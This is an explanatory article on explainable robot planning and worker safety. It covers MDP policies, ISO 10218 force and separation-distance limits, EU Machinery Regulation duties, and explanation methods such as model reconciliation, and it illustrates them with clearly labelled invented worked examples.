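# Explainable robot planning and human safety: the argument and the evidence

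## What is a planning policy, and how are people kept safe around robots today?

Explainable robot planning is a field of robotics and artificial intelligence. It studies robots that choose their own actions, and ways to make those choices understandable to the people around them. Such robots increasingly work within reach of people, and many researchers argue that people are safer beside a robot when they understand how it decides. To judge that argument, readers need to know what a robot's decision consists of and how people are already protected when they understand nothing about it.

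### Markov decision processes and policies

A robot that plans needs a description of its task, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the states the world can be in and the actions the robot can take. It also gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number that scores how good or bad the result is. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state holds everything relevant to what happens next, so the robot can ignore how it got there. A planning policy is a rule that gives the robot's action for every state.

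Take a robot arm that hands a box to a worker. A toy version needs five states: the box lies on the table; the arm holds the box and the worker's hands are free; the arm holds the box and the worker's hands are full; the worker has the box; the box is on the floor. The arm can grasp, wait, or extend the box towards the worker. The designer sets a reward of 10 for a delivered box, −20 for a dropped one and −1 for each moment of waiting. Suppose that extending the box to free hands succeeds 95% of the time, that extending it to full hands succeeds half the time, and that a worker with full hands has a 40% chance of freeing them in any moment that the arm waits. (All these numbers are invented.)

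The best policy now follows by arithmetic. Each state has a value V, the total reward that the robot can expect from there if it acts as well as possible, and the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′. Models of longer tasks usually add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When the worker's hands are free, extending the box is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. When they are full, it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. Waiting has a reward of −1, and the worker's hands become free 40% of the time, so its value V satisfies V = −1 + 0.4 × 8.5 + 0.6V, which gives V = 6. The arm should therefore grasp the box, wait while the worker's hands are full, and extend it once they are free.

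The arm's choice reverses if the worker is much less likely to free their hands. With only a 5% chance in each moment, the expected wait is 20 moments, and waiting has an expected value of 8.5 − 20 = −11.5. Extending at once, at −5, is now the better choice, so the arm pushes the box at someone who cannot take it. The arm makes this choice whenever the probability is below about 7.4%. A worker standing in front of the arm cannot see that threshold or know that it matters.

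So a policy computed from an explicit model can be opaque even though every number in the model is recorded. An engineer can trace the toy example by hand, but a real arm with six joints, each in one of 100 positions, has a trillion configurations before the model includes any boxes or workers, and nobody reads a table that size. Most workers also couldn't use the accurate explanation of a single entry, which is that the expected total came out higher.

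A robot can instead learn its policy by trial and error, without anyone writing down the probabilities. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs motor commands, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights so that high rewards become more frequent. An engineer may then have no model to trace, only the weights. *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, a survey of the field by Sakai and Nagai (2021), observes that making such a policy transparent reveals which action the system has learned to take in each state, but the only reason available for an action is that it should maximise cumulative reward. The survey therefore concentrates on model-based learning, in which a robot keeps an explicit model of its surroundings that it can refer to when a person asks why it acted as it did.

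### What the person believes about the robot

The worker also predicts what the robot will do, using their beliefs about its goals, abilities and surroundings. These beliefs are called the human's model of the robot. Sakai and Nagai illustrate a mismatch with a household robot. A user asks for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot goes to the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user believes there is a cold drink in the refrigerator, but a younger brother drank it that morning, so the robot plans to pour a warm one over ice. The plan is good, but it looks like a fault to the user.

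Better engineering would not remove every such mismatch. Sakai and Nagai argue that robots and people differ so much in body and ability that they naturally plan from different models. To make itself understood, a robot therefore has to estimate what the user expects and compare it with its own reasons. When this fails, the harm they have in mind is that users distrust the robot and stop wanting it, rather than that someone is injured. But the same mismatch could also cause an injury. For example, a worker who is sure that a robot's arm will wait may lean into the space it is about to cross.

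Physical safety is freedom from injury, and researchers measure it by contacts, forces, near misses or the distance between person and machine. Perceived safety is how safe people say they feel, usually on a questionnaire. The two do not always match. A worker may feel at ease beside a robot arm whose scanner has failed, or nervous beside one that would reliably stop a metre away. An explanation could also raise perceived safety without changing how the arm moves, so a questionnaire cannot show whether fewer people get hurt. Most of the physical measures are surrogate outcomes for injury, which researchers use because injuries are too rare to count in a study.

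### The standards, and the limits on force

Industrial safety engineering does not depend on what the worker believes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) sets the requirements in ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including its tools, workpieces and task program. The 2025 edition incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on people and robots that share a workspace. ISO deliberately avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can only verify a whole application as collaborative, never a robot alone. For example, an arm holding a blade poses a different hazard from the same arm sorting foam chips.

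The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people near the robot are working adults. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares the 2011 and 2025 editions, lists consumer products, medical robots and service robots for the public among the exclusions. The household robot is therefore outside this standard, and the protections described below are for factories.

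The most basic safeguard is the protective stop, an automatic halt or slowdown that begins when a person comes too close or a sensor condition fails. It differs from an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand. Engineers may also put a component called a shield between the policy and the motors to block actions whose computed risk is too high. For collaborative work, the standard describes hand-guided control, in which the worker steers the arm directly, and two methods for an arm that moves by itself: power and force limiting, and speed and separation monitoring.

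Power and force limiting permits the moving arm to touch a person and caps how hard. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition carries over limits for 29 regions of the body. It separates a transient contact, in which the struck part can recoil, from a quasi-static one, in which the arm clamps the part against something. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, show how an engineer turns such a limit into a speed, following ISO/TS 15066:

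v_max = p · A / √(μ · K)

In this formula, p is the highest pressure allowed on the body region, A is the contact area, K is the stiffness of that part of the body, and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For a blow to the chest from their KUKA arm, they used a pressure limit of 2.4 million pascals, an area of one square centimetre, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and masses of 40 kg for the person and about 12 kg for the robot. The result is 0.50 m/s, and they ran the arm at 0.42 m/s.

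The calculated speed limit assumes an empty gripper, and carrying a 5 kg box would lower it to about 0.44 m/s. The limit also falls in proportion to the contact area, so a corner with a tenth of that area would allow only 0.05 m/s. Force limiting therefore suits light, rounded, slow machines. Svarny and colleagues read the specification as ruling out any contact between a moving arm and the head, and they had their arm stop whenever a head came near.

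### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring is meant to prevent contact with a moving arm. Sensors monitor the space around the robot, and the robot slows or stops early enough to be still before anyone can reach it. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe this as a function of external observer systems built into the cell, so it need not involve the planning policy. A common arrangement has an outer warning field and an inner protective field. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) covers, a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. The arm's speed falls linearly from normal at the outer boundary to zero at the inner one, so the arm moves at half speed when a person is halfway across the warning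 field.

The size of the inner field comes from a formula in ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition moved the formulas into Annex L of Part 2 and made them binding. As Svarny and colleagues give it, the protective separation distance is

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is the distance the robot covers while it reacts, and S_s is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Suppose a worker walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot arm moving at 0.5 m/s towards the worker. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.2 m.

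| Contribution | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walks while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Arm moves while it reacts | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Arm moves while it brakes | ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Margins | | 0.20 |
| Protective separation distance | | 0.965 |

The arm must begin stopping while the worker is still about 0.97 m away. The braking row includes a factor of one half because we assume the arm slows steadily, which makes its average speed half its starting speed. Svarny and colleagues made the same assumption and called it a slight departure from the specification's very conservative requirements. Using the full 0.5 m/s throughout the braking gives 1.04 m.

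Published distances vary widely. Svarny and colleagues give 1.17 m for an arm moving at 1 m/s that took 0.43 seconds to stop. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small arm at 0.5 m/s, close to the case above. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 m for an arm at 5 m/s, before any allowance for reach or for error in the person's position. That figure looks optimistic because it allows 5 cm for braking, whereas an arm that slows steadily from 5 m/s over the stated 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm.

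Engineers also run the calculation backwards, to find how fast the arm may move at a given distance d. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual form, which is here with the person's approach speed v_h as a positive number, a for the robot's deceleration, T_r for its reaction time and C for all the margins together:

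v_max = √( v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a·(d − C) ) − a·T_r − v_h

In the worked example, the arm decelerates at 0.5 / 0.3, or about 1.67 m/s². It may move at up to 0.5 m/s when a person is 0.965 m away, and up to about 0.21 m/s at 0.6 m. At 0.36 m it has to stand still.

All this caution greatly reduces how much work a robot gets done. Parma and colleagues simulated a pick-and-place job for 15,000 seconds, with recorded human movements nearby. A standard controller, which stays on its path and slows down by the formula above, ran at 15% of its planned speed on average and finished 41 laps. A controller that could swerve around the person finished 994 but strayed far from its path. The researchers warn that the arm might hit fixed equipment or confuse the operator on such detours, so they built a second controller that keeps it close to its planned route. This cut the average path error by 63% in simulation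 and by about half on a real arm. They did not test whether it also reduced confusion. Every controller ran against the same recorded movements, which could not show whether the robot would confuse a person.

Svarny and colleagues looked for a compromise that would slow the work less, using a camera that tracked separate parts of the body. Their arm slowed to its force-limited speed when any part of the worker came near and stopped only when the head came close. This was the fastest of the collaborative arrangements they tried. They timed the task but did not record injuries or near misses, and the camera was not certified for safety use.

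In the worked example, the worker's own walking accounts for 0.64 of the 0.97 metres. Engineers use 1.6 m/s because they must assume that a person whose speed isn't monitored is walking straight toward the arm. If sensors established that the worker was approaching at 0.8 m/s, the distance would drop to about 0.65 m. The formula has no term for what the worker knows, so the distance is 0.97 m whether the worker can predict the arm's movements perfectly or has never seen a robot. The formula also doesn't cover a box slipping out of the gripper once the arm is still. The remaining question is what a worker's understanding of the robot can add to protections that work without it.

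## Why might a robot that people understand be safer to be near?

Understanding a robot can reduce injuries only by changing what somebody does. A co-worker might foresee the robot's next move and keep clear. A supervisor might know when to intervene, and an engineer might find a dangerous rule before the robot goes into service. After an incident, an investigator might find the cause and prevent another. These people need different information at different times, so an explanation that helps one may be useless to the others.

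Researchers usually give the argument in a sentence or two, as the motivation for a technical method. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) write that autonomy can "potentially introduce safety risks to humans when agents behave unexpectedly". They imagine a robot that has to darken a room and could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may be the easiest plan for a robot that has trouble moving around, but the people in the room may not know about that difficulty. The example does not include an injury, but somebody standing under the lamp would have no reason to step aside. Zhang and colleagues then define measures of how easily people can make sense of a plan and how easily they can predict its next task, neither of which counts contacts or near misses.

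Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* that "acting safely is no longer sufficient". Robots mostly use lights, sounds and short text messages to show that a safety rule has triggered, but workers seldom learn from these signals why the robot stopped or when it can resume. Xu and colleagues argue that workers may then misread the robot's intent, or trust it too much or too little. Since the robot has already stopped, any injury would have to come from what the worker does next, such as stepping in front of it when it is about to restart. Xu and colleagues built a system that answers workers' questions about such stops, but have not yet tested it with users.

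### A co-worker who keeps clear

A co-worker's foresight prevents an injury only if several conditions hold. The robot has to be about to do something both dangerous and surprising. The worker has to notice a cue, draw the right conclusion from it and move away in time. If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and the worker needs a second to notice and step back, the cue must come while the arm is more than half a metre away. Foresight also makes a difference only if the protective stop would have failed, because a working stop would have halted the arm anyway.

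A rough calculation shows how these conditions combine. Suppose that people pass close to a robot arm N times a year, and that in a fraction u of those passes the arm departs from its routine and moves into the person's path. The person anticipates a fraction a of these moves and keeps clear. The rest are conflicts, and the protective stop fails in a fraction f of them. Then

contacts per year = N · u · (1 − a) · f

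With 10,000 passes, an unusual move in 2% of them, 60% of those moves anticipated and one failed stop in 1,000 conflicts, there are 200 unusual moves, 80 conflicts and 0.08 contacts a year, or one contact every 12.5 years. (These numbers are invented, like those in the table below.)

| Case | Passes | Anticipated | Stop fails | Conflicts | Contacts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 0.08 |
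| Workers anticipate more | 10,000 | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 0.04 |
| They also pass twice as often | 20,000 | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 0.08 |
| Better stop, same workers | 10,000 | 60% | 1 in 2,000 | 80 | 0.04 |
| No stop | 10,000 | 60% | always | 80 | 80 |
| No stop, workers anticipate more | 10,000 | 80% | always | 40 | 40 |

Raising anticipation from 60% to 80% halves contacts. But workers who feel they understand the arm may start taking a shortcut past it that they used to avoid, and if they pass it twice as often, contacts return to their earlier level. Each pass is still half as risky, so the employer gets more work done with the same level of injury. A study that measured only the risk per pass would show a safety improvement, even though just as many people would get hurt.

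Halving the failure rate of the stop prevents as many contacts as the better anticipation does, and it also protects a visitor who has never seen a robot. The case for making robots understandable is stronger where there is no reliable stop, as with many robots outside factories. The same improvement in anticipation prevents 40 contacts a year there, instead of 0.04.

The formula also assumes that the stop is equally likely to fail whether or not the worker could have seen the move coming. That is doubtful, because a stack of pallets can block both the worker's view of the arm and the sensors' view of the worker. Suppose that 20 of the 200 unusual moves happen behind such a stack, where nobody anticipates them and the stop fails once in 100 conflicts. Those 20 moves cause 0.2 contacts a year, and the 180 moves in the open cause 0.072. Raising anticipation in the open to 80% cuts the total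 from 0.272 to 0.236, a fall of 13% rather than half. A light on the arm would not help a worker behind the pallets, but a spoken warning might.

To support this part of the argument, an experiment would have to put people near a moving robot that sometimes does something unusual, and count how often they are in its path with and without the explanation. People would also have to choose their own route and distance, because otherwise the experiment could not detect extra passes. A quiz about what the robot will do next measures at most the anticipation rate.

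### The legal duty to communicate planned actions

European Union law will soon require manufacturers to make some machines communicate their plans. The requirement is in Annex III, section 1.1.6(g), of the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. "Where relevant", manufacturers must design such a machine so that it responds suitably to people and gives operators an understandable account of its next actions, for example "what it is going to do and why".

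The duty is to communicate with operators, whom the Machinery Regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A colleague who only walks past is an "exposed person" while inside the danger zone, and point (g) does not mention exposed persons. Point (g) is also in a list of ergonomic principles for reducing the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, while the rules on preventing contact with moving parts are in section 1.3. So lawmakers require the communication but do not present it as a way of preventing collisions.

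It's also unclear which robots have "self-evolving" behaviour, since the term isn't in the Regulation's lists of definitions. A robot arm that keeps learning at work would presumably qualify, but one whose policy an engineer computed once and then froze might not, however hard that policy is to read. The Regulation excludes cars, military and police machines, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the Union's separate rules for electrical or radio equipment, which may include some home robots.

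Manufacturers cannot use communication as a substitute for safeguards. Section 1.1.2 requires them first to remove hazards by design, then to add protective measures against those that remain, and only then to inform users about any remaining risk.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, remains in force until then. A recent amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed neither point (g) nor the starting date. EUROGIP, the French occupational-risk organisation, gives the same date in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note it published in August, after the amendment took effect. The amendment mostly removes machinery from the direct scope of the EU's AI Act. It requires the European Commission to add matching requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III, to apply by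 2 August 2028. These may add to what manufacturers must disclose.

### A supervisor who steps in

A supervisor may watch several robots from a distance and be able to halt or redirect them. Understanding the robots helps if one chooses a dangerous action that its safety functions miss and the supervisor can recognise the danger in time to act. The intervention must also leave people safer, and halting an arm that is holding a heavy part over someone's head may not.

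Recognising the danger is hard because a sound plan can look like a fault, as with the household robot that went to the pantry for a cold drink. Suppose that a group of robots makes 10,000 plans a month and ten of them are dangerous. A supervisor who catches eight of the ten and mistakenly halts 1% of the sound plans will halt about 108 plans, about 100 of them by mistake. After a few months, the supervisor may well start to let doubtful plans through. A good explanation could reduce both the mistaken halts and the missed dangers, but a persuasive explanation of a bad plan could lead to over-reliance, in which people trust a robot when it is wrong.

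The ergonomic principles in the Machinery Regulation also include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A supervisor who has to read every explanation in case one reveals a danger is doing that kind of monitoring. The Regulation also allows the emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards, so a manufacturer could not rely on an alert supervisor with a stop button as the main protection.

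Researchers could test whether explanations help a supervisor keep people safe by mixing dangerous plans with sound ones and recording how many of each the supervisor halts, with and without explanations. They would also need to record how much time was left before harm, since a correct halt can still come too late. A questionnaire about trust would not show whether the supervisor halts the right plans in time.

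### An engineer who finds a dangerous rule

An engineer has more time than a supervisor and can change the robot itself. For example, an engineer could find that the arm that hands over boxes pushes a box at a worker whose hands are full if the worker's chance of freeing them in any given moment is below about 7.4%.

An engineer who only watched test runs might see this happen with a worker whose chance was 5%, and respond by raising the penalty for a dropped box. Let D be that penalty and p the worker's chance of freeing their hands in each moment. Extending the box to full hands is worth 5 − 0.5D. Waiting for free hands takes 1/p moments on average, at a cost of one point each, and the handover that follows is worth 9.5 − 0.05D. The arm therefore waits when

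p > 1 / (4.5 + 0.45 · D)

Raising the penalty from 20 to 35 lowers the threshold to 4.9%, so the arm now waits for the worker in the test. But it would still push a box at a slower worker with a chance of 4%. An engineer who can read the rule sees that a larger penalty only moves the threshold. A shield that stops the arm from extending a box towards full hands removes the problem for every worker, provided the sensors can detect when hands are full.

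This benefit depends on the engineer reading the policy the robot runs, or an accurate copy of it. The engineer must also look at the right part, recognise the danger and correct it without creating another. If ordinary testing would have caught the fault anyway, the readable policy saves some time but doesn't prevent any injuries.

Policies inside neural networks are very difficult to explain accurately. In *Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots*, a review article that has not yet been peer reviewed, Oh (2025) suggests training a simpler policy to imitate a complex one and argues that the copy's simplicity supports "safety auditing". Oh tried this on a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The original network reached the maximum score of 500, but the copy's fidelity, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what determines the robot's actions, was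 only 49%. The cart can only go left or right, so if the 49% is the share of situations in which the copy and the original chose the same action, a coin toss would have matched the original about as often. An engineer who audited this copy would learn almost nothing about the original network.

In a fair test, researchers would hide known faults in robot policies and give one group of engineers readable versions of those policies, while another group used ordinary testing for the same number of hours. The researchers could then count the faults each group found and fixed. To connect the result to physical safety, they would also have to run the corrected robots and measure contacts, forces or distances.

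### An investigator who finds the cause

Investigating an injury can only prevent later ones, so it is more useful for a large fleet than for a single machine. An arm that averages 0.08 contacts a year may run for a decade without one, but 500 such arms average about 40 a year, or one every nine days. If a single fault causes a quarter of those contacts, finding it could prevent ten a year, as long as the manufacturer fixes all 500 arms.

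Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, uses an imagined near miss to argue that failures should be traceable. A forklift's AI system should brake when someone steps in front of it, but it fails to recognise a colleague who walks out from behind a stack of boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards, neither the driver nor a safety representative can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because no record shows it.

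The piece also claims that the Machinery Regulation currently has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act, but it overlooks the Regulation's rules on records. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record data on how software-based safety systems reach their decisions, and to keep that data available for a year after collection. A separate log of safety software versions must cover five years, which could help an investigator establish what the machine was running. But both records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These provisions do not entitle the forklift driver or the safety representative to see them.

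An investigator with access to a robot's records still needs them to show why the robot acted as it did. When a fixed rule stops a robot, the record can include the rule and the measurement that triggered it. When a neural network fails to recognise a person, the record may contain the camera image and the network's output without showing why the network failed. An explanation that the robot generates afterwards could be plausible but wrong, and lead the investigator to look for the wrong fault.

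Researchers could stage incidents with known causes, give investigators the records with or without explanations, and count how often the investigators name the right cause. To show that finding the right cause prevents injuries, researchers would need fleet data showing that incidents of the same kind became less frequent after the repair, per hour that the robots worked near people.

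## What can a robot tell people about its decisions?

A robot can describe its whole policy, explain a course of action that somebody watched, or justify a single choice such as a sudden stop. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by which of these three they try to explain. An engineer looking for a dangerous rule needs the policy, while a worker waiting beside a stopped robot mostly needs to know why it stopped.

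### Describing a policy in words

A co-worker who can open a robot's control code may still learn nothing useful from it. Hayes and Shah (2017) addressed this problem in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* by building a system that turns records of a robot's states and actions into short logical descriptions and answers general and specific questions about the robot's behaviour.

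Suppose that a record of the arm that hands over boxes contains three yes-or-no facts about each moment: whether the arm is holding a box, whether the worker's hands are free, and whether the worker is standing on the left. The arm extended the box in two combinations:

- holding a box, hands free, worker on the left
- holding a box, hands free, worker not on the left

Which side the worker is on makes no difference, so the description can leave it out and say that the arm extends the box when it is holding one and the worker's hands are free. Ten such yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations, but the same kind of simplification may still reduce the description to a sentence or two.

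The description can only mention facts that somebody chose to record. If the arm moves differently with a heavy box and the record omits weight, workers will not learn about the difference. A record can also miss rare situations. One that arises once in 1,000 handovers has about a 61% chance of never appearing in a record of 500 handovers, yet it may be when a co-worker most needs to know what the arm will do. Engineers can fill some of these gaps by running the controller in simulation, if they think to simulate the right situations.

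Hayes and Shah demonstrated their system on controllers that used conditional logic, tables of learned values and deep neural networks. They present it partly as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults. But a description like the one above gives the robot's rule but not the reason for it. Workers who read that the arm waits until their hands are free would not learn that it waits only because they usually free their hands quickly. If engineers recomputed the policy for a much slower team, the arm would push boxes at people who couldn't take them.

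### Correcting what the person believes

Another approach treats an explanation as a correction to the person's mistaken model of the robot. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) call this model reconciliation in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. The right explanation therefore depends on what the listener already believes. For example, a user waiting for a cold drink needs to hear that the refrigerator is empty, but the user's brother, who emptied it, already knows.

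An exact version for MDPs comes from Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*. The robot and the person each have a model with the same states and actions, but the models may differ in their starting conditions, transition probabilities, rewards or discount factor. An explanation E is a set of values from the robot's model that the person copies into their own. It is complete if the robot's policy is then the best one in the person's corrected model. The aim is to find the cheapest complete explanation:

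minimise cost(E), subject to the robot's policy being optimal in the person's model after correction by E

Their example is a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a chute and sometimes makes a detour to a docking station, which puzzles a new employee. The station recharges the robot's battery and is also where fragile boxes go for a check. Suppose the robot is carrying an ordinary box and its battery is low. The employee thinks the battery is full and doesn't know what the station is for. A delivered box earns 10 points, the detour subtracts 3, and a robot with a low battery has a 40% chance of reaching the chute unless it recharges. These numbers are invented. The employee could learn up to three facts, and the table gives the value of each route in the employee's model after they learn each combination of facts.

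| What the employee learns | Straight to the chute | Via the station | Detour looks right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7 | No |
| The station recharges the battery | 10 | 7 | No |
| The battery is low | 4 | 1 | No |
| Fragile boxes need a check there | 10 | 7 | No |
| Recharging and low battery | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| Recharging and fragile boxes | 10 | 7 | No |
| Low battery and fragile boxes | 4 | 1 | No |
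| All three | 4 | 7 | Yes |

If every fact takes the same effort to communicate, the best explanation is that the battery is low and the station recharges it. Neither fact is enough alone. Three facts give eight combinations to check, but 20 would give more than a million, so a practical system needs a more efficient search.

The shortest explanation can leave out a fact that matters for safety. Suppose the box is also fragile, and delivering it unchecked earns nothing. Telling the employee about the check is now enough to make the plan look optimal, because in their model going straight to the chute is then worth 0 and the detour is worth 7. But the employee still believes the battery is full and would be surprised if the robot stopped in an aisle. The definition only requires the plan to look optimal, so a designer who wanted people to know about hazards would have to add that requirement.

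Sreedharan and colleagues also define a complete explanation for behaviour that someone has just watched. It only has to correct the person's model enough to make the observed moves reasonably likely under some optimal policy. This shortens the explanation because the robot need not justify what it would do in situations that never arose. In some places in the warehouse, the robot has a 25% chance of slipping and failing to move forward. If it hasn't slipped yet, the explanation can omit this risk, although somebody walking close behind the robot would want to know about it.

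In practice, a robot rarely has a copy of the person's model. Sreedharan and colleagues instead ask observers to read explanatory messages and then judge whether individual moves make sense. A classifier trained on their answers predicts which messages would make a move understandable. The method assumes that the order of the messages doesn't matter and that the new user believes roughly what the observers believed. The second assumption is risky in a warehouse where experienced staff label the moves and a new employee receives the explanations.

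Model reconciliation also treats the robot's model as the correct one, but sometimes the person has found a better plan. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues consider users who ask why a robot took path A instead of path B. The reason may be that B would hit something or that A is better by the measure the planner optimizes, and then the user can learn from the answer. But motion planners often stop searching before they find the best path. In one simulated example, a planner with 10 seconds to search missed the path the user expected, and the explanation was that it would have found that path in 30 seconds. A developer could act on this by giving the planner more time.

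### Choosing the fewest steps to mention

Sometimes a person knows a robot's goal but can't see how its current action helps achieve it. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to wash a shirt and then sees it take the dirty shirt out of the washing machine. "Because the shirt was in the washing machine" is an accurate reason but doesn't help. The user needs to know that the robot is going to soak the shirt in warm water first to make the dirt easier to remove.

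Sakai and colleagues define an explanation as a set E of state-action pairs, each of which gives a situation and what the robot does in it. They look for the smallest set that satisfies

minimise |E|, subject to P(reaching the target state | E) > α

Here |E| is the number of pairs, and α is the level of understanding that the listener needs. Suppose that a person who has heard nothing has a 30% chance of tracing a warehouse robot's route to its goal. The chance rises to 75% once they know which door it uses, and to 92% once they also know which aisle. With α at 0.7, the robot mentions only the door, and with α at 0.9 it has to mention the aisle too. (These figures are also invented.)

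Sakai and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to define a person's understanding or the probability in this formula clearly, so they use an approximation. For each state on the robot's best route, they simulate a few random moves from that state and then follow the policy, counting how often the robot passes through the same state again on its way to the goal. If the warehouse has only one door to the loading area, the robot will nearly always pass through it again, but if there are two parallel aisles, it can take either one. The method picks out bottlenecks like the door. It then simulates the actions the user expected and presents the first bottleneck those actions would miss.

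The bottlenecks for a task are not necessarily the places where people are in danger. If a robot has to cross a walkway and can cross at any of a dozen points, no single point would score highly, because the robot could easily use another. The explanation might therefore not mention the walkway at all. Sakai and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid maze and asked people to rate the explanations, but no one was near a moving robot.

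### Giving rewards or chances of success as reasons

A robot that has learned by trial and error usually stores a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the total reward it can expect after taking that action. These numbers determine its choices but mean little to most people. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, give the example of a robot that goes left because the Q-value of going left is −0.181. They would rather it said that going left has a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal.

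Cruz and colleagues estimate this probability of reaching the goal in three ways. The simplest is to count past runs. If the robot has gone left from a certain place 50 times and reached the goal in 40 of those runs, the estimate is 80%. Counting takes a lot of memory, so the second method learns the probability alongside the Q-values, and the third calculates it from the Q-values with a logarithmic formula. In simulated tasks, the second and third methods gave estimates close to those from counting. The researchers did not yet generate the spoken sentences automatically.

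A chance of success can be correct and still not be the reason for the robot's choice. When the worker's hands are full and there is only a 5% chance of them coming free in any moment, the box-handling arm extends the box at once. Splitting the expected reward by its source shows why:

| | Extend now | Wait for free hands |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for delivering the box | 5 | 9.5 |
| Penalty for dropping it | −10 | −1 |
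| Cost of waiting | 0 | −20 |
| Total | −5 | −11.5 |
| Chance of delivering the box | 50% | 95% |

The arm chooses the action that is less likely to succeed because its designer set a high penalty for waiting. If it gave a 50% chance of success as its reason for extending the box, the worker would ask why it didn't wait. A method that converted Q-values into probabilities but kept them in the same order would be worse, because it would show extending the box as more likely to succeed than waiting. The full table does explain the choice, and an engineer could use it to find the penalty for waiting. But a worker with full hands has no time to read the table and needs a warning before the arm moves.

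### Answers from the safety controller's record

The chance of success would be a low-fidelity explanation of the arm's choice, because it isn't what determines that choice. One way to get high fidelity is to take the explanation from the same data and rules that produced the action. Xu and colleagues designed their dialogue system on this principle, and it explains decisions made by the robot's safety controller. At each time t, the controller has a state

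S_t = ⟨H_t, R_t, E_t, P⟩

H_t describes the worker, including their position and direction of movement. R_t describes the robot's position, speed and load, and E_t describes the surroundings, such as a forklift that blocks the view. P contains the safety limits, such as the smallest permitted distance from a person. The robot's task policy proposes an action, and the controller replaces it with a safer one if it would break a limit. The system then stores a record

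D_t = {S_t, u_t, C_t}

where u_t is the chosen action and C_t is the set of safety constraints that were active at the time.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that carries steel beams across a construction site. A forklift temporarily blocks its view while a worker walks behind some stacked materials. The perception software reports a visibility confidence of 0.52, below the minimum of 0.6, so the visibility constraint becomes active and the robot slows down. If someone asks why, the system looks up the constraint in C_t and answers that sensing confidence fell below the safe threshold. If someone asks why the robot didn't continue at full speed, the system checks that alternative and names the limit it would break.

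A "what if" question takes more work to answer because the system has to copy the state, make the change the worker proposed, and recompute the active constraints with the limits in P unchanged. Suppose the worker is also standing 1.2 m from the robot, the minimum distance is 1.5 m, and the worker asks what would happen if they stepped back to 2 m. This would satisfy the distance constraint, but visibility would still be 0.52, so the robot could not return to full speed. A system that considered only the distance would wrongly tell the worker that stepping back was enough to restore full speed.

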